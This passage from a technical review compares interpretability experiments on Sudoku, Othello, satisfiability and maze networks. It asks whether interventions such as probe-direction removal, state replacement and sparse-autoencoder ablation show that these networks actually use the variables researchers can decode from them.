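| r5c5 | {7} | none | switches off |
| r5c2 | {3, 7} | {3} | switches on |
| r5c8 | {2, 3, 7, 9} | {2, 3, 9} | stays off |

If later layers use the unit contents, the logit of 3 in r5c2 should rise sharply, even though the edit concerns only the digit 7. Replacing the activation of the neuron for r5c2 with its mean should then remove most of the rise. If the edit affected the output only directly, it would lower the logit of 7 in all three cells and could not activate any neuron. Random edits of the same length might switch some neurons on or off, but these should not be specifically the neurons for cells whose candidate count has changed to or from one.

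If the neurons did not respond to the edit, it might be because later heads restored the original facts from the clues. Researchers would need to block those heads or edit several layers before concluding that the neurons do not use the unit directions.

### How far the findings extend

Kniazev and Fijalkow studied one architecture trained on one type of puzzle. They did not check whether the circuit appears in networks of other sizes or in networks trained on traces without backtracking, such as those of Shah and colleagues. They also acknowledge that their causal evidence for the unit directions comes from a single patching protocol.

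The circuit covers naked singles, the most common kind of placement. The 91 neurons stay inactive for cells with more than one candidate, so some other mechanism must promote hidden singles, and another must determine where the model guesses when no singles of either kind remain.

Kniazev and Fijalkow also do not explain how a head's queries and keys select the tokens for a column, only what the head writes after reading them. With one token per placement, this selection may be fairly simple because each token identifies its cell. In Shah and colleagues' three-token format, a head would need information about which column each digit token belongs to before it could attend to the digits in column 5.

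## Interventions on recurrent Sudoku solvers

When Rodrigues and Kang removed their probes' directions from the recurrent solver HRM, its accuracy changed no more than when they removed random directions. But Kniazev and Fijalkow's edits to their transformer changed its top prediction almost every time. The two studies edited different variables in different ways and measured different outputs, which could produce opposite results even if both networks treated their decoded variables the same way.

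### Removing the probe directions

Rodrigues and Kang studied the released HRM checkpoint, which revises a full grid over 16 segments. After the last segment, linear probes on the high-level state H predicted whether a cell's digit also appeared elsewhere in its row, column or box with about 88% accuracy. They predicted whether the digit was correct with 82.5% accuracy. Probes on the low-level state L scored within a point of these figures. (A constant answer might score nearly as well, which would make the directions less meaningful.)

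Rodrigues and Kang then removed each probe's direction from the activations, repeated this with the same number of random directions, and compared the changes puzzle by puzzle. Both removals had effects close to zero. The researchers conclude that the probes show what information is available in HRM's states but not which directions its computation depends on.

The random control strengthens this experiment, but when both effects are near zero, the comparison cannot show whether HRM does not use the direction or can easily compensate for its loss.

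### Replacing whole states

Intervening on an entire state had much larger effects. The table shows the change in cell accuracy in percentage points. Accuracy without intervention was 81.8% in the first three experiments and 78.3% in the last two, which used 250 pairs of puzzles.

| Intervention | H | L |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero in every segment | −19.3 | −19.3 |
| Set to zero in the last segment only | −26.0 | loss of at most 1.0 |
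| Hold at its value after the first segment | −9.1 | negligible |
| Replace in the fifth segment with another puzzle's state | −60.6 | −2.3 |
| Replace in the last segment with another puzzle's state | −66.7 | −0.1 |

Replacing H in the last segment left 11.6% of cells correct. Two unrelated solutions agree in about 11.1% of cells, so almost nothing of the original puzzle's solution remained. The output moved toward the other puzzle's clues and overwrote some of the original ones. This effect is partly automatic, because the output layer reads only H. The replacement in the fifth segment is more informative. L still received the original clues in the eleven remaining segments, yet HRM ended with only 17.7% of cells correct.

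Rodrigues and Kang also moved H between segments of the same puzzle. Putting a late state into the third segment raised accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points. Putting an earlier state into one of the last three segments lowered it by 0.2 to 0.6 points. They conclude that H holds a solution specific to the puzzle and that HRM gradually refines it.

When H was set to zero in HRM's last segment, 55.8% of cells were still correct, counting clue cells. An output layer that read only zeros would have given the same answer in every cell, so the segment must have refilled H before the output layer read it.

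Setting L to zero in any single tested segment lowered accuracy by at most one point, but setting it to zero in all sixteen segments lowered accuracy as much as doing the same to H. HRM can apparently recover when L is removed only once. Removing a probe direction in a single segment could likewise have little effect even if the network uses that direction.

Removing a state can also make it look less important than replacing it does. Zeroing H in the last segment caused a drop of 26 points, while replacing it caused a drop of 66.7. The gap was wider in an HRM trained on mazes, where zeroing L in one segment reduced the share of valid paths by at most 4.5 points, while replacing it from the fifth segment onward reduced the share by 43 to 56 points.

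### The sparse-autoencoder test

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rewrite each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers can set the weights of chosen features to zero, rebuild the activation vector from the others, and let the network continue.

Rodrigues and Kang ranked the 2,048 features in a dictionary by how strongly they were active, then compared removing the top 50 with removing 50 at random. The difference in the released network was not statistically significant.

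They wondered whether HRM's training method had prevented compact features from forming, because it normally passes the error signal through only the last update of each state in a segment. To test this, they trained two new networks, one in the usual way and one with the error signal passing through all the updates within a segment.

| Network | Loss after removing the top 50 features | Loss after removing 50 random features |
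|---|---|---|
| Released HRM | 3.63 points | 3.40 points |
| Retrained in the usual way | 1.59 points | 1.37 points |
| Retrained with the full error signal within segments | 29.64 points | 29.63 points |

The full error signal made the intervention far more damaging, but the top features still had no more effect than random ones. Rodrigues and Kang take this as further evidence that HRM's computation is distributed across its states and does not depend on a small set of features.

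A simpler explanation for the matching losses is reconstruction error. An SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly, so passing them through it can harm the network even when every feature is kept. The study measured the losses against the untouched network, so they include this harm. If reconstruction error caused most of the damage, the losses would be similar whichever features were removed.

The feature counts make this explanation more plausible. Of the 2,048 features, 704 were never active and another 1,095 were active less than 0.1% of the time. A random set of 50 features from the dictionary would contain only about six of the remaining 249. Removing those six would be unlikely to do as much damage as removing the 50 most active features. In the network trained with the full error signal, the two losses differ by only 0.01 points out of nearly 30, which also suggests a common cause.

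Other set sizes give an uneven picture:

| Features removed | Loss, top features | Loss, random features |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.08 points | 2.13 points |
| 32 | 12.12 points | 12.37 points |
| 50 | 3.63 points | 3.42 points |
| 64 | 3.92 points | 4.44 points |

The paper gives the loss for 50 random features as both 3.40 and 3.42. Removing the top 16 features did significantly more damage than removing 16 random ones. With 32 features, removing either set caused a loss of about 12 points, over three times the loss with 50, although the top 50 should include the top 32. Something other than the choice of features must have affected these results. Running the network through the SAE without removing any features would show how much of each loss comes from reconstruction.

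Ranking features by activation strength may also select the wrong ones, as Rodrigues and Kang acknowledge. A feature can be strongly active in every cell without influencing any digit. Miyanishi and Morimura instead ranked HRM's features by the effect of removing them. In one example, removing a feature mainly affected two of the nine boxes. They selected this example and did not include a random comparison, so it shows that a feature can have a local effect but not that HRM relies on a small set of features.

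### How HRM could use a direction and not miss it

The result of the probe experiment has other possible explanations besides distributed computation. Removing one direction may leave much of the information about a variable in place. Rodrigues and Kang's probes for the same variable had an average cosine of only about 0.71 between seeds, so removing one probe's direction leaves about half of another probe's squared length (1 − 0.71² ≈ 0.50), and that second probe could probably still read the variable. For some properties of words in BERT, Elazar and colleagues had to remove hundreds of directions before linear probes failed. Rodrigues and Kang do not report retraining probes after the removal to check whether the information was gone.

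The information may also survive elsewhere. Probes could read repeated digits from L about as well as from H. HRM could also recompute a conflict by comparing a cell's digit with those of its peers, because every cell can attend to every other. *Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar ability to recover in another recurrent solver, which loses no accuracy when its visible grid is reset halfway through 400 steps, as long as its hidden state is kept.

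Direct evidence of rebuilding comes from TRM, HRM's smaller successor. In *Resample the Answer*, Illouz (2026) gave TRM up to 16 further attempts at puzzles it had failed, each continuing from where the previous one had stopped. At the start of each attempt, Illouz replaced one of TRM's two states with random vectors in the blank cells. Compared with continuing without a replacement, replacing the answer state (H) removed 56.8% of the remaining failures, while replacing the reasoning state (L) removed 1.8%.

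Illouz found that replacing TRM's answer state moved the reasoning state further after one step than replacing the reasoning state itself. TRM thus seems to recompute its reasoning state largely from the puzzle and the answer state. If HRM does the same, edits to L could vanish almost at once. Edits to H should last longer, although even a randomized answer state can drift back. On one Sudoku that Illouz followed in detail, the randomized state kept returning to the region of the failed attempt until the fourteenth block of steps.

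Averaging over solved and unsolved puzzles could hide a difference between probe directions and random ones. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* reports shifting TRM's state by 0.01% of its length. Once the attention version had solved a puzzle, even a shift in the direction of fastest initial growth disappeared within 16 steps, though such shifts lasted longer in the version without attention. On unsolved puzzles, shifts in every tested direction, including a random one, grew until they were as large as the state.

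HRM solves about half of its test puzzles. If it behaves like the attention version of TRM, small edits would have no lasting effect on the puzzles it has solved, and on the rest, random edits would disturb it as much as edits along a probe's direction. But removing a whole direction is usually a much larger change than 0.01%, so this explanation needs testing in HRM.

### Blocking attention between peers

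Shen and colleagues intervened on AIR, their variant of HRM with a single shared transformer, by changing the exchange of information between cells instead of a stored variable. They changed which cells each cell could attend to while five trained networks solved 1,000 puzzles. They did this in all L updates, but left the last H update of each segment unchanged because it produces the output.

| Attention | Changed in L updates: cells correct | Puzzles solved | Changed in H updates: cells correct | Puzzles solved |
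|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 83.6% | 55.2% | 83.6% | 55.2% |
| Spread evenly over all positions | 51.2% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 36.9% |
| All cells except the 20 peers | 53.7% | 0.0% | 59.8% | 0.8% |
| Only the 20 peers | 64.2% | 12.8% | 81.7% | 51.2% |
| Only 20 random cells | 51.1% | 0.0% | not reported | not reported |

(Cells could still attend to themselves in the last three conditions.)

Blocking access to peers in either the H or the L updates almost eliminated correct solutions. H updates needed little else, but the networks solved far fewer puzzles than usual when L updates had access only to peers. The share of correct cells was 13 percentage points higher with access to peers than with access to the same number of random cells (20), but the difference varied widely between networks and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053).

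Spreading L's attention evenly also produced more rule violations. The number of cells involved in a repeated digit rose from 0.84 to 1.41 per wrong cell. This ratio can exceed 1 because a correct digit also counts if a wrong one repeats it. Doing the same to H's attention gave 0.91, which was not significantly different from normal. L's attention therefore seems to help keep the digits consistent with one another.

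These results do not show how AIR checks constraints, because a network that eliminates candidates and one that guesses and repairs conflicts would both need the peers' digits. Uniform attention also creates activations that did not occur in training, so some of the loss may come from general damage. Still, the results may explain why removing a conflict direction from HRM changes so little. If HRM also compares each cell with its peers at every update, it does not need to keep a record of earlier conflicts.

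### Comparing HRM with the trace-trained transformer

| | HRM | Trace-trained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded variables | Whether a cell's current digit is repeated or correct | Whether a digit is present in a unit |
| Location | A separate vector for each cell | One vector for the whole board |
| Edit | Remove the probe direction | Copy values along three directions from the next position |
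| Random directions | About the same effect | Not reported |
| Output measured | Accuracy over the whole grid | Logit of one placement |
| Result | Close to zero | A fall of up to 24.8 logits |

A solver that fills naked singles must determine which digits each unit contains. A conflict only indicates that some digit is wrong, not which digit should replace it, and HRM could compute conflicts when needed from the current digits in its outputs, without storing them. The algorithm is even less likely to use a digit's correctness, since a solver generally cannot determine it before finding the solution. HRM could therefore use candidate sets without using conflicts or correctness.

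The edits also differ in what they encode. Kniazev and Fijalkow encoded a specific false fact, that a digit was already in three units. Rodrigues and Kang gave every cell the same value along the probe's direction. If that value meant "no conflict", the edit would have left the encoded answer unchanged in most cells, because most have no conflict.

The transformer intervention had no random control, so its large effect may not be specific to the unit directions. In HRM, the random control rules out a large effect specific to the tested directions, but there could still be one too small or brief to change the final grid.

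The choice of output measured may matter most. Changing one cell in every puzzle from right to wrong would lower HRM's accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, and an edit can shift a cell's logits considerably without changing its top digit. In the transformer, much of the fall in the logit may also be a direct effect of the edit. Editing a direction for "this digit is repeated" is less likely to have such an effect, because there is no obvious reason for that direction to favour one digit over another. We could therefore see a large effect in the transformer and almost none in HRM even if later computation in both networks didn't use the edited variables.

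There may still be a real difference between the networks. The transformer computes its next placement from a single vector, so that vector has to combine information from the whole board. HRM has a vector for every cell and can read from each cell's peers repeatedly, so it may have less need to store unit contents, or may store them only briefly during an update.

### An experiment that could decide

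Researchers could first apply HRM's test to the transformer. They would remove the unit directions throughout the solving trace, remove the same number of random directions in a second run, and compare the shares of puzzles solved. If the shares were similar, the removal method could explain HRM's null result. If removing the unit directions lowered the share much more, the variables or the networks would have to explain it.

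The other half of the comparison requires probes for candidate sets in HRM. Rodrigues and Kang did not probe for these in their Sudoku experiments, and no later study appears to have done so. The closest measurement is their comparison of SAE features with labels for naked and hidden singles. None of the 14 features they list as most specialized had naked or hidden singles as its best-matching label, but a linear probe might still find candidates spread over many features. Anyone training such a probe would also have to decide whether to compute the candidate labels by elimination from the clues alone or from the digits in HRM's current grid.

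Once such probes outperform probes on the raw clues, researchers could transplant candidate information between two runs of the same puzzle, one with an extra digit in the input. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* that adding tentative digits to the input can redirect TRM from the same starting state. In one trained network, searching over such digits raised the share of puzzles solved from 87.85% to 99.75%. Such runs could therefore supply realistic activations for the transplant.

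The two undecided cells from the proposed transformer test would also work here. Cell r5c2 can hold 3 or 7, and r5c8 can hold 2, 3, 7 or 9. The experimenters would edit the candidates encoded in L to remove 7 from both cells, then read the logits from H after its next update. If HRM uses the candidates, the logit of 3 should rise relative to the other digits much more in r5c2, where 3 is the only digit left, than in r5c8. Random edits of the same length should not produce this pattern.

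HRM's output layer reads only H, so an edit to L can affect the logits only through a later update, whereas the edit in the transformer experiment could reach the output directly. The experimenters might have to repeat the L edit at every L update to keep HRM from restoring the original candidates. If the predicted pattern appeared, HRM would be using candidate information even though it is insensitive to the conflict directions. Suppose instead that the pattern did not appear even with repeated edits, but the transformer passed an equivalent test with its direct route to the output blocked. The opposite results would then probably reflect a real difference between the networks.

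## The same question in satisfiability, Othello and maze models

Transformers trained on the board game Othello come closest to passing the test proposed for the Sudoku networks. When researchers edited the encoded board, the networks predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, including some that were illegal before the edit. The evidence from Boolean satisfiability is more mixed. One small transformer tries all possible answers at once instead of propagating constraints. Researchers can read solutions from a graph network, but they don't know whether its output depends on them.

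### Reading the Othello board

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can change squares far from where it was played. In Sudoku, by contrast, a digit stays the same unless the solver retracts it.

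Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called OthelloGPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only the list of squares played, but its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases. When they removed from the training data all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was 0.02%, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

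Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe did little better on the trained network than on an untrained one, while an MLP probe recovered almost the whole board. They concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found a linear representation by relabelling each disc as "mine" or "theirs" from the viewpoint of the player about to move.

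| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy, untrained network | Best accuracy, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 73.3% | 79.6% |
| MLP | Black, white, empty | 74.6% | 98.3% |
| Linear | Mine, theirs, empty | 37% | 99.6% |

The arithmetic explains why the labels matter. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

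c = m × t

No weighted sum of m and t gives this product, so a linear probe that has to predict the colour at every move fails even if the network encodes both factors perfectly. On black's turns alone, c equals m and the problem does not arise. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes noticing this when a neuron in layer 5 responded to one pair of colours on odd moves and to the reverse on even moves. A linear probe trained only on odd or only on even moves was nearly perfect, and it worked reasonably well on the other moves once he flipped its predictions.

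Nanda suspects that the MLP probe extracted m and t and multiplied them itself. The untrained-network control showed that the probe was not computing the board from the moves alone, but it could not rule out that the probe did this last step. A failed linear probe may therefore mean that the researchers chose the wrong variable. The same caution applies to HRM, whose Sudoku probes tested for conflicts and correctness, not candidates.

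The 37% for the untrained network in the last row is too easy a baseline, because always choosing the most common label for each square and move gives 61.8%. The probe on that network had apparently not learned even the label frequencies. The trained network's 99.6% is far above both figures.

Later work found the board state in other networks too. Hazineh and colleagues read it from a single-layer Othello transformer with a linear probe. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and report that all of them learned the board layout.

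### Editing the board

Li and colleagues tested whether OthelloGPT uses the encoded board by changing one disc in it. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the MLP probe's output matched the new board, and repeated this in five successive layers. For a new board with N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg used the linear directions to replace gradient descent with an addition at each layer.

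| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Recolour a disc (gradient descent) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on boards that legal play cannot reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Recolour a disc (adding a probe direction) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc (adding a probe direction) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

These results are stronger evidence of use than the fall in a placement's logit after the Sudoku edit. Recolouring a disc can make different moves legal on different boards, depending on the other discs in its lines. Adding a fixed vector could not directly produce the right moves on each board, so later layers must combine the edited square with the rest of the board. The baseline is no edit, rather than an edit along random directions, but a random edit would rarely produce a specific new set of legal moves.

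A null result from these edits can also mislead, because an edit may fail when it covers too few layers or has the wrong strength. In one example from Li and colleagues, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour, and the change lasted only after they repeated the edit in later layers. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also had to edit enough layers before the predictions changed. Baldwin's *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* gives examples where a single edit after layer 4 was enough, but only after some tuning of its strength.

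Baldwin also found that edits could have side effects. In one position, recolouring the disc in corner A1 should have left the legal moves unchanged. But the directions for A1 and its neighbour B2 overlapped, so the edit recoloured B2 as well, and the network gave a legal move at B4 a low probability. Probes read the board most accurately in layer 6, whereas replacing the whole encoded board worked best after layers 4 and 5.

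Another of Baldwin's experiments shows more clearly that a probe can decode a feature without providing a way to control it. He trained a network on games in which each sequence favoured one corner of the board, and a probe identified that corner with up to 99% accuracy. However, a probe on a network trained only on ordinary games also reached 93%, because the corner can be guessed from where the discs are. Pushing the activations toward another corner sometimes changed the top move, but never removed the old preference, and stronger edits made the predictions incoherent. The edits also changed the encoded board at once, so the probe's direction did not isolate the preference from the position of the discs.

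### What successful edits leave open

Even a successful edit does not fully determine how the network stores the board. A linear probe for every square and label has 192 directions in total. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, fitted a more compact description, with one vector r for each square and one vector f for each label. A matrix B, computed from the activations, records which label belongs to which square:

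score(square s, label c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

This probe still reaches 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. Its structure resembles that of the Sudoku candidate directions, which also share components across cells. But edits based on either description brought the errors close to zero, so we can't tell from the edits which description is closer to the network's own format. Lee and colleagues also tried many edit strengths on each test board, which makes low errors easier to reach.

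An edit can work even when the probe direction is inexact. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on pairs of Othello-like games with different rules. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Probe directions for this variant and for ordinary Othello had an average cosine of about 0.67, yet editing the model's representation of the variant's board with the ordinary Othello directions worked nearly as well as using the variant's own. Chawla and colleagues edited all eight layers, which they acknowledge may be more than necessary.

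A successful edit also doesn't show that the network always relies on the board. In the second half of a game, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. This also happened when they checked only the squares needed to make each move legal. Editing the board still worked in these positions, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may have a simpler way to find legal moves late in the game, alongside one that uses the board.

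Training data also matters. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites a finding by Vafa and colleagues about a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games. This network predicted a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board, so its predictions depended on more than the current board. Cao and colleagues themselves found that linear probes can separate legal moves from three kinds of illegal ones, but they leave editing the probe directions to future work.

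### Many local rules

A network can use an accurate representation of the board without computing it by a compact algorithm. Some researchers argue that OthelloGPT combines many rules, each tied to particular squares. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe a neuron that responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The neuron then pushes the encoded state of B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs", because it is now the other player's turn. Two occupied squares do not guarantee a trapped line, so other components have to correct the rule when it is wrong. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* examines a more exact kind of rule, based on how many discs would flip in one direction before a disc of the other colour is reached.

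Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict its activation. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activation.

They tested the rules by ablation. For each square, they chose two patterns of discs that make a move there legal and set the neurons for the first pattern to zero. If the rules are right, this should affect the model's predictions mainly when the first pattern makes the move legal.

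| | First pattern present | Only the second pattern present |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's logit | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% of cases |
| The same, outside the central 4×4 squares | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% of cases |

The second pattern is a strong control because only the reason the predicted move is legal differs. The neurons clearly contribute to their patterns, but the move usually kept much of its probability when they were ablated. Singh and colleagues infer that other mechanisms also support it. Ablating the Sudoku neurons for a naked single moved nearly all the probability to another cell, so fewer other mechanisms seem to support that prediction.

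### A transformer that checks every assignment

A satisfiability problem asks whether some choice of true and false values meets a list of conditions called clauses. In 2-SAT, each clause names two literals (variables or their negations), at least one of which must be true. Take the clauses

(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)

If x₁ is false, the first clause forces x₀ to be true and the second forces x₂ to be false. This step, called unit propagation, corresponds to filling a naked single.

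In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to judge whether formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables were satisfiable. It classified 99.76% of test formulas correctly, but they found no propagation in it. The first layer gathers the two literals of each clause at one position. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy, and one strongly active neuron is enough to make the output "satisfiable". Five variables allow only 32 assignments, so the network can check them all at once. This shortcut is not available for a Sudoku with more than 50 empty cells.

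To test this account, Palumbo and colleagues wrote it as a program. They first checked whether the program's intermediate results matched those decoded from the network. They then translated the program's results back into activations, substituted them for the network's own, and checked whether the final answer stayed the same.

| Intermediate result | Matches the network | Answer unchanged after replacement |
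|---|---|---|
| List of clauses, ignoring the order of literals | nearly 100% | 96% |
| Active neurons, predicted by decision trees | 82% | 98.7% |
| Active neurons, predicted by simple lists of assignments | 69% | 99.7% |

The choice of variable mattered here too. The match in the first row fell to about 15% when "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" were treated as different clauses. The network represents the clauses but does not reliably keep the order of their literals, and that order has no effect on the answer.

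The last two rows show that an intervention can succeed with an inaccurate description, so the experiment supports the general algorithm better than it supports the exact role of each neuron. The simple lists predicted the neurons' activations less well than the decision trees did, yet replacing the activations with the lists' predictions changed fewer answers. A likely reason is that any one active neuron is enough for "satisfiable", so mistakes about which neurons are active often cancel out. The replacements also worked this well only when the researchers gave active neurons a value of 2, well above the 0.5 cut-off for "active". Without this increase, 25% of the answers changed with the decision trees and 13.5% with the simple lists.

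### Solutions in a graph network

In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) trained NeuroSAT, a network that keeps a vector for every literal and clause and passes messages between them. Its only training label was whether each problem had a solution. It answered correctly on 73% of satisfiable problems with 40 variables.

To read out a solution, Selsam and colleagues sorted the literals' vectors into two clusters, treated one as true and the other as false, and then tried the reverse. One of the two assignments solved the problem in 70% of the satisfiable cases. The solution must already be in the vectors, because the readout learns from no labels and tries only two of the 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) possible assignments. It therefore needs no control for a flexible probe.

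It is less clear whether the network's answer depends on the solution. Its output layer computes a vote for each literal and averages the votes, but the votes match the solution only by chance. The output may respond to the formation of two clusters without distinguishing which literals are true. Selsam and colleagues did not test this by editing the vectors.

NeuroSAT also shows little sign of building up a partial assignment. In a two-dimensional plot of one run, the true and false literals stayed mixed until they separated suddenly near the end, though the plot could miss partial information in the other 126 dimensions. In a separate experiment, the same design learned to predict whether each literal appears in at least one solution, which corresponds to the strictest version of a Sudoku candidate set. It made reasonable predictions within a few rounds, without a sudden transition. But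 the training labels supplied this information, so the result does not show that a network would form such sets on its own.

*Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) constructs a transformer whose written solving trace reproduces the steps of DPLL, a backtracking search that uses unit propagation. This proves that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. To test a trained solver, researchers could edit its activations to encode x₁ as false in the example above. If the solver uses the partial assignment, it should then write x₀ as true and x₂ as false.

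### Mazes and a comparison of the cases

The HRM maze results also don't show that the network uses what can be decoded from it, because Rodrigues and Kang got their large effects by replacing a whole state, not a decoded variable. A more specific edit would close one passage in the encoded maze. If the network uses this encoding, closing a passage on the predicted path should make it predict a detour, while closing a dead end elsewhere should change nothing. Opening a passage should change the path only if the new route is better.

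The table compares the cases by what researchers decoded and how they tested its use.

| Case | Decoded variable | Main control | Intervention | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OthelloGPT, board | Mine, theirs or empty | Untrained network; no edit | Add probe directions | Predictions match the edited board |
| OthelloGPT, favoured corner | Which corner a player prefers | Probe on a network trained on ordinary games | Add probe directions | Partial change, with side effects on the board |
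| OthelloGPT, neurons | Patterns that make a move legal | Another pattern for the same move | Set neurons to zero | Specific but incomplete effect |
| 2-SAT transformer | Clauses and satisfying assignments | Comparison of internal states | Substitute a program's results | Answers mostly unchanged |
| NeuroSAT | A complete solution | Clustering without labels | None | Decodable, use untested |
| HRM, mazes | Properties of maze cells | Probes retrained with other seeds | Replace a whole state | Large effect, not tied to a decoded variable |
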